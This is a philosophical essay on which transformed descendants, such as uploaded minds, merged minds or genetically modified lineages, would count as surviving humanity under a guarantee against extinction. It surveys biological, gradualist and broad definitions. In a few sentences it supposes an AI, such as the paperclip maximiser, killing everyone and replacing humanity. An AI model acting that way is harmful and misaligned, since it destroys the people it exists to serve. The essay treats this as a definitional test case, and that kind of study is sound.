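# Which transformed descendants would count as surviving humanity: criteria for uploads, merged minds and modified lineages

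## What a guarantee of human survival leaves undefined

Human extinction, in the plainest sense, is the end of the species *Homo sapiens*. A survival guarantee is a commitment that humanity will not go extinct or be replaced. It might be written into a treaty, a constitution or the design rules of a powerful technology, and it would have to hold for centuries or longer. In that time, the people it protects may edit their genes, link their brains or move their minds onto computers, and someone would eventually have to decide whether the resulting beings are still humanity.

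The words "humanity must not go extinct" do not define which successors would count as humanity. A successor is any being or population that exists after present humans and might count as continuing humanity. A continuity criterion is a rule for deciding which successors do count. Possible criteria include biological descent, gradual rather than abrupt change, psychological continuity (roughly, the persistence of memory and character), recognizably human values, and the successors' own view of what they are.

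Public commitments can leave the meaning of human survival undefined without anyone noticing. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, published a 22-word statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. Most readers took "extinction" to mean the death of the species, but Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, argued that some notable signatories belong to a tradition that uses the word differently.

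### Definitions in use

The narrow definition of humanity covers only *Homo sapiens*. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns starts from the dictionary version, all living human beings taken together, and grants that it makes extinction easy to recognize, because humanity ends when the last human dies. She then describes cases in which the species survives but something else seems to be lost. In one, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, so human bodies live on without complex language, art or science. In another, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. In a third, a climate disaster or a world tyranny makes every human life wretched.

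Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would say humanity had ended in these cases. This claim appeals to an intuition that is much stronger for the virus than for the wretched world. People who suffer under a tyranny are still people, so it is a mistake to call them extinct, however terrible their lives are.

Broad definitions also count successors that meet some further condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2013 paper that Finneron-Burns quotes, defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". He reasons that the biological concept of a species need not match what anyone has reason to value. If people changed themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with today's humans, that need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what they became.

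In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord speaks of humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and he adds that if we "give rise to new kinds of moral agents", the term should include them. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use a different condition, moral status, which is roughly how much a being's interests count. Their paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) defends the view that the far future should dominate many present decisions. Torres (2025) reports in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that they use "human" to mean *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if those descendants belong to another species or are not biological.

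### Agreement on the word, disagreement on the outcome

Torres shows that these definitions can depart far from ordinary speech. He combines Bostrom's with a minimal definition of extinction, under which humanity is extinct if something of the type "humanity" existed at one time and nothing of that type exists later. Suppose an artificial superintelligence kills every person on Earth and survives. It is intelligent and originated on Earth, so if software can be alive, something of the type "humanity" still exists and human extinction has not occurred. Greaves and MacAskill's wording gives the same result if the machine has our level of moral status and counts as our descendant. Torres adds that one could still call the event a horrible catastrophe, though it would be closer to genocide than to the murder of everyone, since "humanity" would persist.

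Two people can therefore both oppose human extinction and want opposite things. One may want to preserve *Homo sapiens*, while the other is a transhumanist, someone who favors using technology to move beyond present human nature, and is working to create a posthuman species that will take our place. Torres concludes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) that the sentence "I oppose human extinction" has no meaning until the speaker says what the term covers. At least one philosopher, Derek Shiller, has defended replacing humanity, arguing in 2017 that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives could have the planet's resources.

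Torres is a hostile source on the motives of transhumanists and longtermists, and some of the charges go beyond what the definitions imply. Counting posthumans as human does not imply that anyone should be killed to make room for them, and Torres concedes that a new species might live alongside the old one. But the logical point does not depend on the charge about motives. If *Homo sapiens* disappears, a guarantor who uses a broad definition can still say, truthfully by that definition, that the guarantee has held.

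For finer distinctions Torres separates several kinds of extinction:

- **Terminal extinction** happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out entirely and forever, whether or not anything follows.
- **Final extinction** happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out and leaves no successors.
- **Phyletic extinction** happens when *Homo sapiens* turns into a new posthuman species. Biologists know the general pattern as pseudoextinction, the end of a species through change into another.
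- **Normative extinction** happens when there are successors, but they lack something that successors ought to have, such as consciousness.

The use of these labels is not entirely consistent. Torres defines terminal, final and normative extinction in the 2023 article. In a comment under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, where the phyletic kind appears, "terminal" also requires that we leave no successors. The list above follows the 2023 usage.

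In a stock example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies. Torres classes this as terminal extinction, because the species is gone, but not as final extinction, because the AI is a successor. It is also normative extinction for anyone who wants the future to contain more than paperclips. A guarantee against final extinction alone would therefore allow this outcome. A guarantee against terminal extinction would rule it out, but would also rule out a future in which every human freely chose to become something else. A guarantee against normative extinction is only as definite as its list of required attributes, and people disagree about what belongs on the list.

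### Deferring the question

Researchers on catastrophic risk have mostly known about the gap but not addressed it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, organized twenty-nine directions of technical research around preventing human extinction. They chose extinction over global catastrophe in general partly because it seemed more concrete and easier to agree on. They count an AI of world-changing power as misaligned if humans could not survive its deployment. But they left out the debate over whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations of human minds continued to run. They had in mind Hans Moravec's picture of people replacing themselves with digital copies, and Robin Hanson's of an economy in which modified and selected emulations do most of the work.

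Critch and Krueger left the question unanswered because they suspected that the answer would make little difference to most existing approaches to safety, though it could become important later. That is a fair reason for a research agenda, since an engineer trying to stop a machine from poisoning the atmosphere does not need a theory of uploads. But a guarantee meant to last has to cover the later period in which they thought the answer might matter.

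The deferral continued in March 2025, when the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, held a debate on whether to prioritize preventing extinction or improving the future. *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* framed extinction as the loss of Earth-originating intelligent life. After readers complained that this definition was hazy, the organizers added a note conceding that the problem was hard to solve. One participant in the discussion thread wrote of futures in which "we" survive "even if all the humans die", which makes sense only if "we" is defined broadly.

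Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define extinction narrowly, to mean that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. They treat permanent loss of human influence over civilization as a separate outcome, one that could befall even a large and prosperous population. A guarantee against extinction alone, under this definition, would therefore still hold after people had lost all say in their future. They class biological extinction as existential on the assumption that it would end humanity's prospects, and they acknowledge that an assessment in which successors could carry those prospects forward "would need to define continuity".

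### Test cases and controls

Three imagined successors are different enough from us, and from one another, to put pressure on any definition of continuity.

The *uploaded population* consists of minds run on computers. An upload reproduces the processing of a particular human brain. Within one year, technicians scan everyone, destroying their brains in the process, and the uploads live on and create new minds. Bostrom's description of a successful upload, which Finneron-Burns quotes, includes the preservation of memories, skills, values and consciousness. The test case assumes only that the processing is the same, and whether this also preserves consciousness is part of the dispute.

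A *merged mind* forms when people link their brains until one stream of thought replaces many. All the bodies may still be there, but there are no longer separate people, each with a private point of view.

The *modified lineage* is the product of 400 generations of genetic editing, or ten thousand years at 25 years per generation. Its members descend from present humans but could not have children with them, and their emotions differ from ours.

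Any criterion should be checked against two control cases. The first is the ordinary succession of generations. In little more than a century everyone now alive will be dead and other people will have taken their places, and no one calls that extinction. A criterion that failed to count those people as surviving humanity would be useless, however well it handled other cases. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which persists only if new trees replace the old ones. Ordinary succession involves more than replacement, though. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines generations that follow one another with no knowledge that any earlier one existed. He remarks that the species would survive, but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost.

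The other control case is a possibly conscious and flourishing AI that replaces everyone and was built without copying any human mind. This case tests how permissive a criterion is. Someone may decide on reflection that the AI counts as humanity, but a guarantor who takes that view should say so in advance, because few of the people relying on the guarantee would expect it.

| Case | *Homo sapiens* only | Bostrom | Ord | Greaves and MacAskill |
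|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generations | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Uploaded population | Does not count | Counts | Counts if uploads are moral agents | Counts if uploads are descendants with comparable moral status |
| Merged mind | Counts while the bodies live | Counts | Counts if it is a moral agent | Counts if it has comparable moral status |
| Modified lineage | Does not count if it is a new species | Counts | Counts if its members are moral agents | Counts if its members have comparable moral status |
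| Unrelated AI | Does not count | Counts | Counts if it is a moral agent we gave rise to | Counts if "descendant" covers machines we build and its moral status is comparable |

Bostrom's column gives the same answer throughout, so his definition does not distinguish an uploaded grandmother from a program with no human ancestry. Ord's definition barely distinguishes them if both are moral agents. Greaves and MacAskill's might, depending on what "descendants" means. The narrow definition counts a merged mind as long as the bodies are alive, even though no individual person may be left.

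### Identity, value and promise

Arguments about successors often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the successor is the same thing as humanity, whether its existence is valuable, and whether it would fulfill the guarantee of human survival.

Sameness can mean numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, or similarity, which is having features in common. Two copies of a newspaper are alike but are separate things. A woman of fifty is the same person as the girl she was at five, though the two have little in common. The distinction also applies to whole populations. If creatures on a distant planet thought and felt exactly as we do, their existence would not mean that humanity had survived the death of everyone on Earth. Conversely, a modified lineage may be continuous with us but unlike us. A definition based only on capacities, such as reason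 or moral agency, measures similarity. The words "Earth-originating" and "descendants" add a historical connection, and some connection of that kind is needed if the question is whether *we* survive.

Finneron-Burns distinguishes what constitutes humanity from what makes it worth preserving, and finds writers unclear about which they mean. Frick holds that the value of humanity gives us reason to see that it survives in a flourishing state. This could mean that humanity ends when flourishing ends, or that it continues but loses what made it worth preserving. The second reading is easier to defend, for the reason suggested by the earlier example of the wretched world. Finneron-Burns herself includes reason, culture and flourishing in her definition, along with human bodies. The concept of normative extinction likewise builds a value judgment into the meaning of "extinction", so people who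 agree on every fact about a successor may still disagree about whether extinction has happened.

What a promise requires depends on what the people relying on it understood it to mean. Torres holds that most people take human extinction to mean the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, but offers no survey evidence. If that is right, a guarantor who promised to prevent extinction and then uploaded everyone without asking would have broken the promise, however happy the uploads were. If a population agreed beforehand that uploading counts as survival, the guarantor could upload them and keep the promise, even if philosophers decided that the uploads were, strictly, something new. A flourishing AI that replaced everyone could be very valuable and still not be what the guarantor promised.

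### What a usable criterion needs

It matters whether each condition in a criterion is necessary, meaning that a successor must meet it to count, or sufficient, meaning that meeting it is enough. Earthly origin may well be necessary for being humanity, but it is not sufficient, since beetles also originated on Earth. Greaves and MacAskill treat descent and comparable moral status as individually necessary and jointly sufficient for a successor.

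A guarantor can make two kinds of error about which successors count as humanity. In a false acceptance, it counts successors as humanity when they are not, so humanity is gone but the guarantor believes it has survived. In a false refusal, it fails to count successors who are humanity, and may then withhold protection from them or try to stop a change that people had every right to make. Adding necessary conditions lowers the risk of false acceptance but raises the risk of false refusal.

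A usable criterion should first fit the clear cases. It has to count our grandchildren, and it should not count the paperclip AI.

Someone must also be able to check whether the guarantee has been met. The narrow definition allows this, since inspectors can look for living humans, although Finneron-Burns asks whether two or three people would count as humanity if one does not. Broad definitions are harder to apply. Outsiders can test an upload's memories and skills, but they have no comparable test for consciousness, and no instrument could measure moral status.

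Finally, a criterion has to resist manipulation by parties who want to escape the obligation. Torres imagines posthumans who keep the remaining humans in pens, as people keep sheep, and a guarantee that required only some living *Homo sapiens* would still be met in that world. Under a broader criterion, whoever builds the successors might also choose the experts who certify their moral status. Or a party might keep resetting the baseline, the population or date used for comparison, so that each change looks small while the total grows without limit. Fixing the baseline in advance would prevent this, but it would mean judging remote descendants by comparison with people long dead.

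## Biological descent

Biological descent is the most familiar rule for who counts as human, and it comes in two forms. The membership form is the narrow definition of humanity, under which only *Homo sapiens* counts. Persson and Savulescu (2010) treat this as the basic sense of "human" in *Moral transhumanism*, where they use the word as a term of biological classification. Under the descent form, a successor of any species counts if it descends from *Homo sapiens* by biological reproduction. Our grandchildren would count under either form, but a lineage that has edited its genes for ten thousand years might count only under the descent form.

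A biological rule is comparatively easy to check, and under it a machine cannot become our descendant by behaving as we do. But the version that requires membership in the human species depends on what a species is, and biologists disagree about that.

### Interbreeding and lineage

Biologists have more than twenty prominent definitions of "species", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*. Two kinds matter most for judging whether humanity has survived. Under the interbreeding concept, a species is a group of organisms that can have fertile offspring with one another but not with outsiders. Populations on separate islands still belong to the same species if they could interbreed on meeting. Under a lineage concept, a species is a line of ancestors and descendants that forms a branch on the tree of life, and an organism belongs to it through its parents.

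Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, lists three things that accounts of species generally have in common: shared genealogy, similar genomes and the potential to interbreed. Living humans have all three, so it makes no difference which one we use to classify them. Genetic editing could change that, since people with an unbroken human ancestry might end up with genomes unlike ours and be unable to have children with anyone like us.

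To define *Homo sapiens*, a trait would have to occur in every member for as long as the species lasts, and in nothing else for as long as there is life on Earth. Evolutionary theory makes it unlikely that such a trait exists. Mutation or chance can remove a trait from some later member of the species, and a single exception would show that the trait was not essential. Other species may also have the trait, through common ancestry or because similar conditions favored it twice, as with the opposable thumbs of primates and pandas.

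In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual rather than a class. Copper is a class, because any atom with the right structure is copper, wherever it is and whatever its origin. An individual, in this sense, is a particular thing with its own place and history, such as a single animal, and its parts must be connected to one another.

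Hull argues from the role of species in evolution. Natural selection can make a rare trait common only if parents pass it to their offspring. Inheritance requires a causal connection between generations, and therefore a connection in space and time. If species are the things that evolve, each must be a continuous historical entity, and an organism is part of its species much as a cell is part of a body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares belonging to a species with belonging to a family, since a boy's best friend is not his brother even if they look just alike.

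Under the Ghiselin–Hull thesis, an organism is human if and only if it belongs to the human lineage. Rationality, sociability and moral agency are not required, since an organism can be born without them and still be human.

Some philosophers disagree. Richard Boyd treats a species as a cluster of similar features that persists because of mechanisms such as interbreeding and shared development, and he makes similarity the final test of whether organisms belong to the same species. On his view, a heavily modified lineage could stop belonging to *Homo sapiens* even though its descent was unbroken. According to the encyclopedia, however, members of a species vary in their features and in the mechanisms that produce them, and biologists group them together because of their genealogy.

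That is a good reason to classify animals by lineage, but it does not give a guarantor a way to decide where the human lineage stops. Our line of descent runs back through earlier species to the first living things and may continue into new species. Hull himself argued that the boundaries between species are vague, because most new species form slowly.

### Ending without dying out

Dinosaurs are the usual example of pseudoextinction because birds descend from them, although many other dinosaur lines died out. Pseudoextinction is hard to establish from fossils. People sometimes say that *Hyracotherium*, a small horse-like animal, is pseudoextinct, but nobody knows whether modern horses descend from it or merely share an ancestor with it. The paleontologist David Archibald has estimated that as many as a quarter of the recorded extinctions in three lineages of early mammals were pseudoextinctions.

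Some of these endings result from naming. A chronospecies is a stage in a single lineage that changes continuously without branching. Paleontologists give the later animals a new name because they differ so much from the earlier ones, although no population died out at the boundary. If all our descendants changed together, *Homo sapiens* could likewise end because a taxonomist decided to classify them as a new species. Whether a guarantee in the membership form held would then depend on that decision, and a party that wanted to escape its obligation could try to influence the taxonomist.

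When only part of a population changes, the ancestor can persist beside its offspring. Polar bears evolved from brown bears, which still exist. Similarly, if some people edited their children heavily and others refused, *Homo sapiens* would survive in the people who refused. This would satisfy the membership form even if they numbered a few thousand among billions. Under the strictest lineage concepts, though, every split ends the ancestral species, so even the people who refused would belong to a new species.

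Resemblance can also mislead paleontologists, who sometimes think a vanished group has reappeared in later rocks when they have found a different group with a similar form. D. H. Erwin and M. L. Droser named these cases Elvis taxa in 1993, after the impersonators who appeared following Elvis Presley's death. *Rhaetina gregaria*, a shelled sea animal, seemed to have survived the end-Triassic mass extinction because shells from before and after it looked the same from the outside, but their internal anatomy showed that the later ones belonged to another genus. On Aldabra atoll, rising seas wiped out a flightless rail about 136,000 years ago. When the water fell, related birds recolonized the atoll and flightlessness evolved again.

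If some future process produced people like us who were not descended from us, they would be the human version of an Elvis taxon. Under a lineage concept, they would not count as humanity, even if they could have had children with us.

### Two worked examples of genetic change

An unbroken line of descent can lose almost all of its original genome. Suppose editors replace a random 1 percent of the genome with different sequences in each generation. Any original stretch has a 99 percent chance of surviving each round, so the share left after *n* generations is 0.99 raised to the power *n*. Half remains after about 69 generations, or roughly 1,700 years, and about 1.8 percent remains after 400 generations. If the editors never changed the same place twice, they would replace the entire original genome in 100 generations.

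Every child in this scenario still has parents, so a lineage concept can include every generation. A criterion based on genetic similarity would exclude the later generations, but it would need a threshold, and there is no mathematical reason to choose 50 percent over any other number. The editing would also leave little evidence of ancestry in the DNA, so anyone checking whether generation 400 descended from us would have to rely on records of who was born to whom.

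In the other example, two populations can interbreed only if at most 100 generations separate them. The present population, G0, could breed with G100, and G100 with G200, but G0 could not breed with G200. Populations so far apart in time never meet, so one has to imagine bringing them together, perhaps by freezing eggs and sperm.

Membership in the same species should be transitive: if A and B are the same species, and B and C are the same species, then A and C are too. The ability to interbreed is not transitive, so it cannot by itself define a species over long periods. One fix is to count populations as one species whenever a chain of interbreeding populations connects them. G400 then belongs to *Homo sapiens*, but so does every later generation, however much it has changed, and so do our fish ancestors, because the same chain connects us to them.

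Another repair is to fix G0 as the baseline and require the ability to breed with it. The people of G100 then count and their own children do not, although parents and children are as alike as in any other family. (Whether anyone can justify a sharp line through a series of small steps is the sorites problem, which affects more than biology.)

Both examples go far beyond present technique. One percent of the genome is about 30 million letters of DNA, slightly fewer than the single-letter differences between humans and chimpanzees. As of 2026, human germline editing, which makes heritable changes, can alter one or a few genes in an embryo, but not reliably, since an edit may reach only some of the embryo's cells or damage DNA elsewhere. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with the tool CRISPR to try to disable the gene for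 a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child with edited genes was born later, and a Chinese court sent the scientist to prison. The twins are still children, so their edited genes have not reached a second generation.

### Bostrom's objection to the species criterion

Bostrom would deny that the biological boundary of *Homo sapiens* tells us what to preserve, even if biologists agreed on where it lies. In *The Future of Humanity*, he says the species could become extinct either by turning into one or more new species or life forms, or by dying out with no meaningful replacement. Because he defines humanity broadly, he does not regard both as disasters. In his *Existential Risk* FAQ, he takes the same view of merging with intelligent machines or replacing ourselves with them, though he adds that such a change might be a catastrophe if the new beings had far worse lives than ours.

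In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that some posthuman lives would be extremely good. Part of his case is that what we value could survive the loss of the species. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity, for staying healthy, thinking or feeling, far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He compares becoming posthuman with growing up. An adult has lost some of an infant's abilities, such as learning a language without an accent, but has gained many others, and no one thinks it bad for a child to mature. His definition does not mention ancestry or breeding, and he allows that a posthuman might still be human, depending on what we mean by "human".

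Bostrom also denies that biology supplies a standard for a good human life. If evolution gave each of us a function, it would be to spread our genes, and replacing those genes would defeat that function. But he knows of no moral philosopher who thinks a good life consists in spreading one's genes. He finds much in human nature "thoroughly unrespectable" alongside much that is admirable, so being part of human nature is no reason to think something good.

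The species could also survive the killing of every living person. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) imagines that someone instantly and painlessly kills the whole human population and replaces it with six billion new, very similar human beings. The number of *Homo sapiens* would be the same before and after, but Bostrom holds that we should strongly resist this because human beings are not disposable.

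In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Torres calls a related difficulty the Problem of Good Extinction. In the example, our species evolves millions of years from now into *Gedanken experimentus*, which is better than we are by any uncontroversial standard. Anyone who defines existential risk as human extinction has to call their arrival a catastrophe.

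These arguments succeed against the idea that nothing outside our species is valuable, but they do not establish what people want from a survival guarantee. A couple can admit that the neighbors' children are more gifted than their own without wanting to exchange them. Likewise, people can believe that posthumans would live better lives and still want their own kind to continue. The objection is also weaker against the descent form, because *Gedanken experimentus* descends from us and a guarantor who cared only about descent could welcome it.

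### Enhancement as a route to extinction

Rueda constructs and then rejects an argument that there might be a duty to end the human species if posthuman lives would be better than ours.

Heritable genetic edits could accumulate, and some might bring in genes from other animals. If edited and unedited people could no longer have viable offspring together, they would be separate species under the interbreeding concept.

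The ethical part extends Julian Savulescu's principle that people who are going to have a child ought to choose, from the children they could have, the one with the best prospects. Most people expect humanity to keep having descendants, so if the principle applies to humanity as a whole, humanity ought to create whichever successor species would have the best lives. Rueda calls this the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, under which enhancement must aim at a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than what came before.

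For a strict utilitarian, who adds up well-being without regard to who has it, the principle could require self-extinction. If a posthuman life contained twice as much well-being as a human one, replacing humans would increase the total even if the posthuman population were somewhat smaller. The self-extinction Rueda has in mind is the end of humanity as a collective, for the benefit of its improved descendants, and does not involve killing anyone.

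Rueda raises three objections to the principle:

- **Replacement.** Large parts of humanity would refuse to take part. The likely result is a world divided between humans and posthumans, with new inequalities and possibly violence, and a partial replacement would not achieve the principle's own aim.
- **Justice between generations.** People living before the change, and the animals used in research, would bear heavy costs for beings who may never exist. An asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway.
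- **Alignment.** Posthumans may not value what we tried to give them. Transhumanists themselves say that we understand posthuman life about as well as a chimpanzee understands ours. Posthumans might even be dissatisfied with their own level of well-being and seek to replace themselves in turn.

Rueda concludes that there is no duty of self-extinction and that a full program of posthuman evolution would be ethically flawed. The objections about replacement and justice depend on circumstances, and they would weaken if everyone consented and the burdens were small. They also concern whether to make the change, not whether the resulting beings would be humanity. Rueda calls the outcome human extinction, which assumes the membership form. Under the descent form, the same event would be humanity altering itself, so humanity would not have been sacrificed.

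Rueda leaves open a problem that matters more to a guarantor. Moderate enhancements, each acceptable for its benefits to health or ability, could together produce a new species that nobody intended, over a very long time. A ban on deliberate replacement would not prevent this.

### Property H

A defender of the biological criterion can drop the species boundary but still require some form of relatedness. Sauchelli (2025) examines a definition of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asking whether "us" can include some of our descendants while excluding dangerous AIs. In his example, environmental damage leads all our successors to develop inheritable traits that biologists would rightly assign to a new species. They still speak some of our languages, appreciate most of our culture and improve on our technology. He suspects that at least some people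 who write about existential risk would not call this our extinction.

Sauchelli defines a property, H, which a being has if it is either *Homo sapiens* or another kind of biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*. The relation can be partly cultural, and can include being a successor able to appreciate and develop what we have made. Nonbiological AIs lack H, so if one killed every being that has H, humanity would be extinct.

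He then asks whether H is compatible with theories of what we fundamentally are, and finds difficulties with both main theories. Animalism, the view that each of us is a human organism, would have to be amended to let us outlast our species. The amended view might require related species to keep certain features of our genus, such as walking on two legs, tool use, complex social life and language. But H is an open-ended list of alternatives, which makes it doubtful that H could determine what we are.

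The amended view also gives a questionable answer in another of Sauchelli's cases. The environment deteriorates suddenly, and people survive only by gradually replacing their bodies with nonbiological material, keeping just the upper brain or the nervous system. They may later return to biological bodies. The amended view counts this as extinction because the original organisms did not persist. Sauchelli suspects many people concerned with existential risk would disagree.

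Theories on which we are minds face a different difficulty. If a person could survive as an upload, then we could lose H without ceasing to exist, and its disappearance would not necessarily be our extinction. Anyone who expects to survive uploading has to give up either that belief or the definition. People who think that minds require biology could add a suitable biological nervous system to the definition, which gives a modified property that Sauchelli calls H\*. But a nervous system might matter only because minds happen to need one under our laws of nature, in which case the mind would still be what makes a being one of us. Sauchelli allows that defenders of H\* could be content if it picks out the right beings, whatever the reason.

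A guarantor can also accept that, since a guarantee needs a rule for sorting populations, not a theory of what a person is. The phrase "properly related" is the weak point for this purpose. If it requires only ancestry, H covers every biological descendant, including any whose minds are nothing like ours. If it also requires language and culture, H is no longer a purely biological criterion, and its defenders have to say how much of each is enough. It would also be odd to require walking on two legs of people who live in weightless habitats.

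### The criterion applied to the cases

The table treats simple descent separately from the two ways of deciding membership. It also adds two cases that specifically test biological rules: descendants who have lost the ability to reason, and people whom machines grow from stored genomes after everyone else has died.

| Case | *Homo sapiens* by interbreeding with present humans | *Homo sapiens* by lineage | Descent from *Homo sapiens* |
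|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generations | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Uploaded population | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Merged mind | Counts while the bodies live | Counts while the bodies live | Counts while the bodies live |
| Modified lineage | Does not count | Depends on where the species ends | Counts |
| Unrelated AI | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
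| Descendants without reason | Counts if they could breed with us | Counts unless they are a new species | Counts |
| People from stored genomes | Counts | Depends on whether copying a genome continues a lineage | Depends on whether copying a genome is reproduction |

Every biological rule classifies both controls correctly, and none of the broad definitions of humanity does so as clearly. The merged mind passes because its bodies are human, as it did under the narrow definition.

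The uploads fail this criterion because they lack living bodies, so humanity counts as extinct within the year of scanning, even if every upload remembers its childhood and believes that it has survived. If the uploads really are the same people, this is a false refusal of all of humanity. Each upload still derives causally from a particular brain, and Hull's argument requires only that traits pass from one generation to the next, by genes or by other means. A generous notion of lineage could therefore include the uploads and the new minds they create. Defenders of the criterion have to explain why inheritance counts only when it passes through a living body.

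The opposite problem is that a biological test would accept descendants who cannot reason. Finneron-Burns's virus, which removes the capacity to reason, would leave *Homo sapiens* alive by any biological test, and slow evolution toward the same condition would leave our descendants alive. Anyone who shares her intuition that humanity has ended will regard this as a false acceptance. Requiring every individual to be able to reason would wrongly exclude newborn babies and people with severe brain damage, who are plainly human. A guarantor could instead require that the population include members who can reason. This would deal with the virus without excluding anyone from humanity, but it adds a condition unrelated to ancestry.

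If everyone dies and automated equipment produces children from stored genomes a thousand years later, whether they continue our lineage depends on how the equipment makes them. If it thaws frozen embryos, the lineage arguably never ended, since the embryos were living human organisms with human parents. If it builds DNA from a digital file, no living thing connects those children with us. They are still not an Elvis taxon, because their genomes match ours through copying rather than coincidence. A guarantor who accepts the file as a link has less reason to reject uploads, which also begin as information copied from human bodies. A guarantor who rejects it must say that of two children with identical genomes, the one from an embryo is human and the one from a file is not, although no examination could tell them apart. Even if both children count, someone must still decide whether a thousand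 years without a living person had already broken the guarantee.

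## Gradual and abrupt change

Children built from a stored file are troubling partly because no living person raises them or hands anything on to them. Under a gradualness criterion, this kind of break between us and our successors decides whether they count as humanity. They count if present humans turned into them by small steps, but not if they replaced humans suddenly. Beings enormously different from us could still be humanity if they emerged through ten thousand years of slow change, but the same beings would not be if someone manufactured them next year to take our place.

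People may accept this for three reasons. A person or a population might survive a series of small steps but not one large step. Slow change also gives people time to notice mistakes, and it gives each generation a chance to agree to the next step, refuse it or turn back. Only the first reason is metaphysical, and the other two could hold even if speed had no bearing on identity. A government would still be wise, for example, to upload one small town before uploading everyone.

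### One percent a month

The best-known argument about gradual uploading comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*. He imagines tiny devices that attach themselves to neurons, learn to imitate them and then take their places. In his example, silicon circuits that do the same job replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month, so after 100 months none of the original brain is left. If Dave-n is the person after n months, the argument runs:

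1. For every n below 100, Dave-(n+1) is the same person as Dave-n.
2. If that is true at every step, then Dave-100 is the same person as Dave.
3. Therefore Dave-100 is Dave.

The second premise holds because identity, like membership in a species, is transitive. Chalmers supports the first by saying it is hard to see how changing 1 percent of a system could change which person it is. If someone insists that it could, Chalmers reduces the step to replacing a single neuron. Anyone who still objects must accept that the ordinary death of brain cells may be killing us without our knowing.

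The argument assumes that Dave stays conscious, which Chalmers defends separately. Otherwise, Dave's consciousness could vanish when one tiny part changed, or fade while he went on behaving normally and insisting that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe. He adds that if the brain also keeps running throughout, consciousness continues from moment to moment, so there is a single stream of consciousness and, plausibly, a single person.

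Chalmers then imagines speeding the process up. If Dave survives an upload that takes years, it is hard to see why he would not survive one that took hours, minutes or seconds. The limit is instant uploading, in which the whole brain is replaced at once. If Dave survives that too, his survival never depended on the process being gradual. Chalmers does not fully commit to this last step. He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the partly replaced brains in between are vital to preserving identity, and he calls gradual uploading the safest kind.

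In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) rejects the inference that a person who survives the early steps of gradual replacement also survives the late ones. He thinks he could survive having 1 percent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since fairly common head injuries do comparable damage, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Silicon circuits work, unlike Lego, but Weir replies that this matters only if working in the same way preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. He also repeats Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider's objection that conscious experience might continue throughout the process but belong to Dave, the original person, at first and to someone else later.

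Chalmers can answer part of this, because his first premise covers the ninetieth step as well as the first, and a brain that was 90 percent Lego would have stopped working long before. But that answer relies on the circuits doing the right job, so small steps alone do not ensure that the person survives.

### Heaps and Greta Garbo

Chalmers acknowledges that his argument has the form of a sorites (from the Greek for "heap"). Pummer's *Sorites on What Matters* divides such arguments into an initiation premise (ten billion grains of sand are a heap) and a tolerance premise (taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap). Applying the tolerance premise often enough implies that a single grain is a heap. An argument of this form can still be sound. For example, subtracting one from an integer always leaves an integer, however often it is repeated. But the plausibility of each step is poor evidence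 for the whole series.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) built a series of cases in which the end is not in doubt. He starts with a Physical Spectrum, a range of possible operations in which surgeons replace some share of your cells with exact duplicates. They replace 1 percent in one case and 50 percent in another, and at the far end they destroy your body and build a replica from new matter. Parfit reports that most people find it least implausible that the resulting person would be you in every case.

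In Parfit's Combined Spectrum, the new cells are not duplicates of yours. After the smallest operation, you wake with slightly different eyes, a few apparent memories of the film star Greta Garbo's life and a new enjoyment of acting. Each larger operation replaces more of your body and mind with hers. At the far end, scientists destroy your brain and body and make a replica of Garbo as she was at 30. That person has no connection with you of any kind, so we can no longer say that the resulting person is you in every case.

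One remaining possibility is that there is a sharp line somewhere in the range, where a few extra cells make the difference between waking up and dying, although nobody could ever find it. The other, which Parfit accepts, is that the question of whether the resulting person would be you is empty in the middle cases. It would have no answer even if you knew exactly which cells and memories would remain.

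The operations in Parfit's spectrum are alternatives, not stages in one life. A defender of gradual change can instead imagine a woman going through the same alterations a few cells at a time over 50 years. Each week she would remember the week before and carry on with her plans. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives even a complete overhaul of the mind's design if every stage is reasonably continuous with the last. But anyone who says this about the slow version must accept that a survivor may have nothing in common with the original, which is hard to accept if the aim is to preserve humanity.

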